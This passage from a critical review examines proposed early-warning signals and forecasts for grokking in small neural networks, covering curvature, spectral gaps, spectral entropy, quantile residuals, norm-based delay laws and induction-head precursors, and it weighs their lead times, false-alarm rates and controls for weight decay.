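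These warnings come early but are little help in predicting when a network will grok. At a learning rate of 0.0005, two networks on the command task triggered the warning at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The paper does fit a formula for the command task, with t as the step at which the network groks:

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18.

The formula accounts for 99% of the variation in lead time (on a logarithmic scale), but mostly because t, the grokking step, appears on both sides. Lead time is t minus the step of the alarm, and in slow runs the alarm comes so early that lead time and t are nearly equal. For the slowest run, with t = 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which is longer than the run. It also can't be used to find t from the alarm, because an alarm at step 1,500 is compatible with grokking near step 4,700 or near step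 29,000.

The paper does not give a false-alarm rate. It reports no false positives among six control runs, but that figure is the number of controls that grokked, so it doesn't show how often the alarm went off. The paper also says that curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in earlier modular arithmetic runs that did not grok. This is well over the tenfold threshold, so the alarm would have gone off in those runs unless the defect stayed below 20.

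The paper also gives evidence that the signal helps cause grokking. Removing the part of each gradient that lay outside the main directions of the weights' path delayed or prevented grokking on both tasks, as it had in earlier work on modular arithmetic. But this intervention discards part of every update, so it may slow learning for reasons unrelated to curvature. Boosting the defect halved the time to grok on the bracket task but had no effect on modular arithmetic.

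### Detecting weight decay instead of the transition

The runs that grokked used weight decay and the six controls did not, so the signal could reflect only that setting, which the experimenter already knows.

Most of the controls in Xu's *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) have the same problem. Xu measures how strongly the last 20 updates to a transformer's attention weights share directions, using the 20 × 20 matrix of their inner products. Each of the matrix's 20 eigenvalues measures the strength of one independent direction. The signal is the gap between the second and third eigenvalues, which shrinks as the network groks.

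Xu tracked this gap in 36 runs on six operations modulo 97. The last column of the table shows how well a rule that flags every run with weight decay would have performed.

| Runs | Weight decay | Gap shrank sharply | Flagged for having weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok | 1 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| The same four operations | 0 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Two operations that do not grok | 1 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
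| The same two operations | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The gap does better than the simple rule only on the two harder operations with weight decay, where it gives one false positive instead of six. This is some evidence that the gap detects more than the setting, but the evidence comes from only six runs.

The gap also gives no lead time. Xu measures its fall by dividing its value early in training by its value after grokking, which can only be done once grokking is over. *Early-Warning Signals* repeats the measurement on its own two tasks and finds that the gap falls by a factor of 4.5 to 50. It compares the gap's peak before grokking with its value at the step when grokking occurs, and an engineer would not know that step in advance either.

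Better controls would keep the weight decay. The curvature study included two runs, one on each task, that kept it and failed to grok. These are the study's most informative negatives, but its run-by-run tables omit them. Another option is to train networks on random labels with all other settings unchanged. These networks would memorise the labels under the same weight decay but have no rule to find, so any alarm would be false.

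### Spectral entropy

In Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, all the main runs had weight decay. The signal measures how many directions a network uses in its last hidden layer. The team records the hidden vectors for 512 training examples and calculates how their variance divides among d independent directions. If direction k has a share p_k of the variance, the spectral entropy is

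−(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d.

The entropy is 1 if all directions have equal shares of the variance and 0 if one direction has all of it. The network had 128 directions. At the start, the entropy was typically 0.78, which is what 44 equally strong directions would give. At the moment of grokking, it was 0.609 on average, which corresponds to about 19 equally strong directions.

The team trained ten transformers on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97, and all ten grokked, at step 14,360 on average. They report that entropy fell below a threshold of 0.609 before grokking in every run, with a mean lead of 1,020 steps. That cannot be right if the threshold was fixed, because 0.609 is the average entropy at grokking. The individual values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one run grokked while its entropy was still above 0.609.

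The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which detects a fall of more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps. This rule detected such a fall before grokking in all ten runs, but in only five of ten on a task of composing permutations. The team attributes the misses to those networks grokking within 5,400 steps, which left little time for such a fall.

All ten addition runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. In a separate experiment, a network without attention was trained on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, which is a clear false positive. The team concludes that low entropy is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

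Their intervention casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. During training, they mixed 10% of another example's hidden vector into each example's hidden vector, which on average kept the entropy above 0.609. All ten networks still grokked, about 5,000 steps later than usual. The extra delay suggests that entropy matters, but mixing also blurs the information about each example, which could slow learning by itself.

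### An alarm with its false alarms counted

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report false alarms as well as lead times. They trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 for at most 6,000 steps.

Their signal needs no test data. Every two steps, they record the log of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarise these 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Quantiles can show changes that an average would hide. If the values rose for half the examples and fell for the other half, for instance, the average could stay the same while the distribution spread out.

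Within each 500-step window, the team fits a linear model that predicts the quantiles at one time from those just before. They then run the model from the start of the window to reconstruct the rest. The residual is the size of the reconstruction error divided by the size of the data.

For example, if a single value moves through −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, a model that halves it at each step reproduces the series exactly, and the residual is zero. If the last value is −3 instead, the best single multiplier is 0.62. Starting from −4, the model then gives −2.5, −1.5 and −0.9, and the residual is 0.40. A high residual therefore means the network has stopped changing in the regular way a linear model can describe.

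The main rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two windows in a row. Wang and colleagues tested it on 17 runs with new random seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not generalise in time. They also show how looser and stricter rules would have performed.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs warned in advance | Other runs flagged | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
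| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The main rule gave ten warnings, and grokking followed four of them. Since 5 of the 17 runs grokked, a warning raised the chance of grokking only from 29% to 40%. The 95% intervals are also wide, at 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead.

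On an older set of seeds, the same rule flagged none of the 16 runs, 5 of which grokked. Over both sets, it warned of 4 of the 10 grokking runs and flagged 6 of the 23 others.

The underlying score ranks runs better than these counts suggest. On the new seeds, the grokking run had the higher score in 56 of the 60 possible pairs of a grokking and a non-grokking run. But an engineer with a single run has nothing to rank it against and needs a threshold fixed beforehand. A threshold of ten times the baseline gave no warning on the older seeds, so it does not carry over reliably, even to the same task and network.

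Weight decay also makes the negatives here harder to interpret. The team trained each seed at strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and left out the runs at 2, which generalised early. The numbers suggest that the grokking runs on the new seeds all had a strength of 1 and that the 12 others had weaker weight decay. Some of the team's networks without weight decay generalised only after 500,000 steps. A few of the negatives may therefore have been runs that would have grokked after the 6,000-step limit, in which case alarms on those runs were not clearly false.

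The weight norm was better than the residual at classifying runs but worse at warning of grokking. Wang and colleagues scored 22 runs by the highest value that each signal reached. When a grokking run was paired with a non-grokking run, the norm was higher for the grokking run in 98% of pairs, as expected, since it depends directly on weight decay. The residual was higher for the grokking run in only 41%, worse than chance. They then set each signal's threshold to flag half of the non-grokking runs on the older seeds. On the new seeds, the residual warned of 3 of 4 grokking runs, a median of 274 steps ahead, and the norm warned of none.

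The residual seems most useful for locating a transition. When the team perturbed the weights by 1%, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps changed by an average of 9.0 percentage points in high-residual windows and 2.9 in low-residual windows. The network is therefore more fragile when the residual is high, and a researcher could use this to decide which checkpoints to examine closely. But halving the learning rate when the alarm went off stopped one network in ten from grokking and did not reliably speed up the rest.

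### Naming the step

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law*, Truong and colleagues turn their law into a forecast that one can make soon after the network fits its training data. They estimate the one missing quantity, the squared norm after grokking, by fitting

squared norm after t steps = A × ρ^t + C

to the first 100 steps after fitting. C is the level at which the curve flattens out, and 1 − ρ is the contraction rate. At the rate they measured, the squared norm falls by only about 13% in 100 steps, so C is an extrapolation from a short first stretch of the curve.

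In a test on 60 seeds at one setting (addition modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1), the forecasts had a mean error of 34.6% of the true delay. All of them were within a factor of two of the true delay, and 57 of the 60 were too long.

Truong and colleagues attribute the error mainly to chance differences between seeds, but the standard deviation of the delay was only about 19% of its mean. If the delays were roughly normally distributed, always guessing the average delay would give a mean error of about 15%, less than half the formula's. Most of the formula's error comes from consistently forecasting too long a delay, and dividing each forecast by 1.34 would remove much of it. However, finding that correction would require a few earlier runs at the same setting, and those runs would also provide the average delay.

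The formula could be more useful for untried settings, where there is no average to use instead, but the 60 seeds do not test this. They also do not test the accompanying rule for giving up, which is to stop or raise the weight decay if the squared norm at fitting is no more than twice C. All 60 networks grokked, so there were no failures to detect.

Truong and colleagues recommend training for 1.5 times the predicted delay. This is a safe but generous training budget, on average about twice the actual delay.

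The spectral entropy paper, by the same team, offers a forecast that changes as training goes on:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65.

The formula gives about 13,300 remaining steps at an entropy of 0.78, 4,700 at 0.70 and 1,300 at 0.65. It accounts for 54% of the variation in the remaining time, compared with 7% for a similar formula based on the weight norm.

The team reports a mean forecasting error of 3 to 4%, but measured only one step before the network groks. By then, predicting that the network will grok at the next measurement would be off by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4% of the average run. For a forecast made at an arbitrary point in training, the team's 95% interval is ±6,000 steps, which is wide given that the average network groks at step 14,360.

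The entropy at which a network groks varies between runs, which causes much of the difficulty in forecasting. In one of five repeat runs, the network grokked at an entropy of 0.654, when the formula still predicted about 1,500 more steps. Another grokked at 0.555, but the formula gives no prediction once entropy falls below 0.609.

The team also claims an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true step. Nobody can identify that moment until the network has grokked, and a poor forecast can pass through the right answer by chance. A constant guess also does well on this measure. In two of the five repeat runs, guessing the average of 14,260 steps would have been within 20% of the true step from the start of training.

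### Forecasts that fail when the training changes

Howe's benchmark of 466 runs covers modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. Many runs include interventions, such as clamping the weight norm or adding a prior, which change the time of grokking by up to a factor of 100. Researchers can therefore calibrate a forecaster on ordinary runs and test it on altered ones.

Long lead times were possible within one training regime. On the digit task, a forecaster that combined several measurements had a median lead of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then fixed the predictions before training fresh networks, and the median lead was 18,000 steps.

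Howe calibrated forecasters on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions. The interventions broke the usual link between the weight norm and generalisation, so the norm no longer gave any advance warning. The combined forecaster also failed, because it relied on the norm to avoid false alarms. A simpler probe of the contents of the hidden representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was more prone to false alarms when a run only looked as if it were about to generalise.

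Anyone who tunes an alarm on past runs would face this trade-off, because the measurements that prevent false alarms on familiar failures may be the ones that stop working under a new training recipe. Howe reduced the problem by combining the probe with limits on the norm taken from earlier experiments rather than fitted to the benchmark. That forecaster kept a lead of 12,400 steps, 53% of the delay, and missed no runs. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between digits and arithmetic in either direction.

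Every forecaster exceeded the 5% limit on a set of arithmetic runs that included networks which had formed the right internal structure but could not generalise. These networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump. The benchmark does not separately score the loss-oscillation signature of Notsawo and colleagues, so it does not show how that signature compares with later signals.

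The most impressive early result came from a label-free probe based on the spectrum of the network's internal signals, which gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation. In a confirmation test with rules fixed beforehand, however, the probe raised false alarms on new runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe found that it had largely been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of generalisation. The new runs exposed this weakness, which also affects controls without weight decay.

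### A precursor in small language models

Howe had more success with induction, an ability that has a known precursor. When a sequence of words occurs twice in a text, a language model with this ability can copy what followed the first occurrence. Induction tends to appear abruptly, but it depends on an attention head that looks back at the previous word, and this head forms first.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different seeds. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared two alarms. One went off when the previous-word head passed a set strength, and the other when the training loss fell below the best threshold, chosen in hindsight.

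| Alarm | Rank correlation with the time of the event | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-word head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The loss ranked the runs just as well, but its alarm came when the change was already happening, and in at least one run it was 25 steps too late. The correlation alone would not have shown this difference between the two measures.

The head also predicted the step of the event precisely enough to be useful. Howe used half the seeds to set an interval of 300 steps around the predicted time, and the interval contained the event for all 15 of the other seeds. Guessing the middle of the observed range every time would have been wrong by up to 875 steps. Intervals set by the same rule also contained the event in all 10 runs of a wider model on text with less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs on a new language of the same type.

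To measure false alarms, Howe trained ten networks on text without repetitions and five one-layer networks, which cannot support this form of induction. None triggered an alarm. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without induction. The head formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction, producing ten false alarms. Counting the head as an alarm only if copying improved slightly at the same time removed all ten. The median lead with this combined rule was 1,900 steps.

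Halving the learning rate more than doubled the time between the head and the ability. But across 80 runs, the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the event. A rule based on this proportion correctly covered all five runs at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

These models had no plateau at perfect training accuracy, so the result does not show that grokking is equally predictable. Possible similar precursors in modular addition include neurons that settle on a shared frequency and hidden features from which a refitted readout can already generalise. Researchers could set an alarm rule for each precursor using one set of seeds, then test it on new seeds and on networks trained on random labels with the same weight decay. The random-label runs would give a false-alarm rate that differences in weight decay could not explain.
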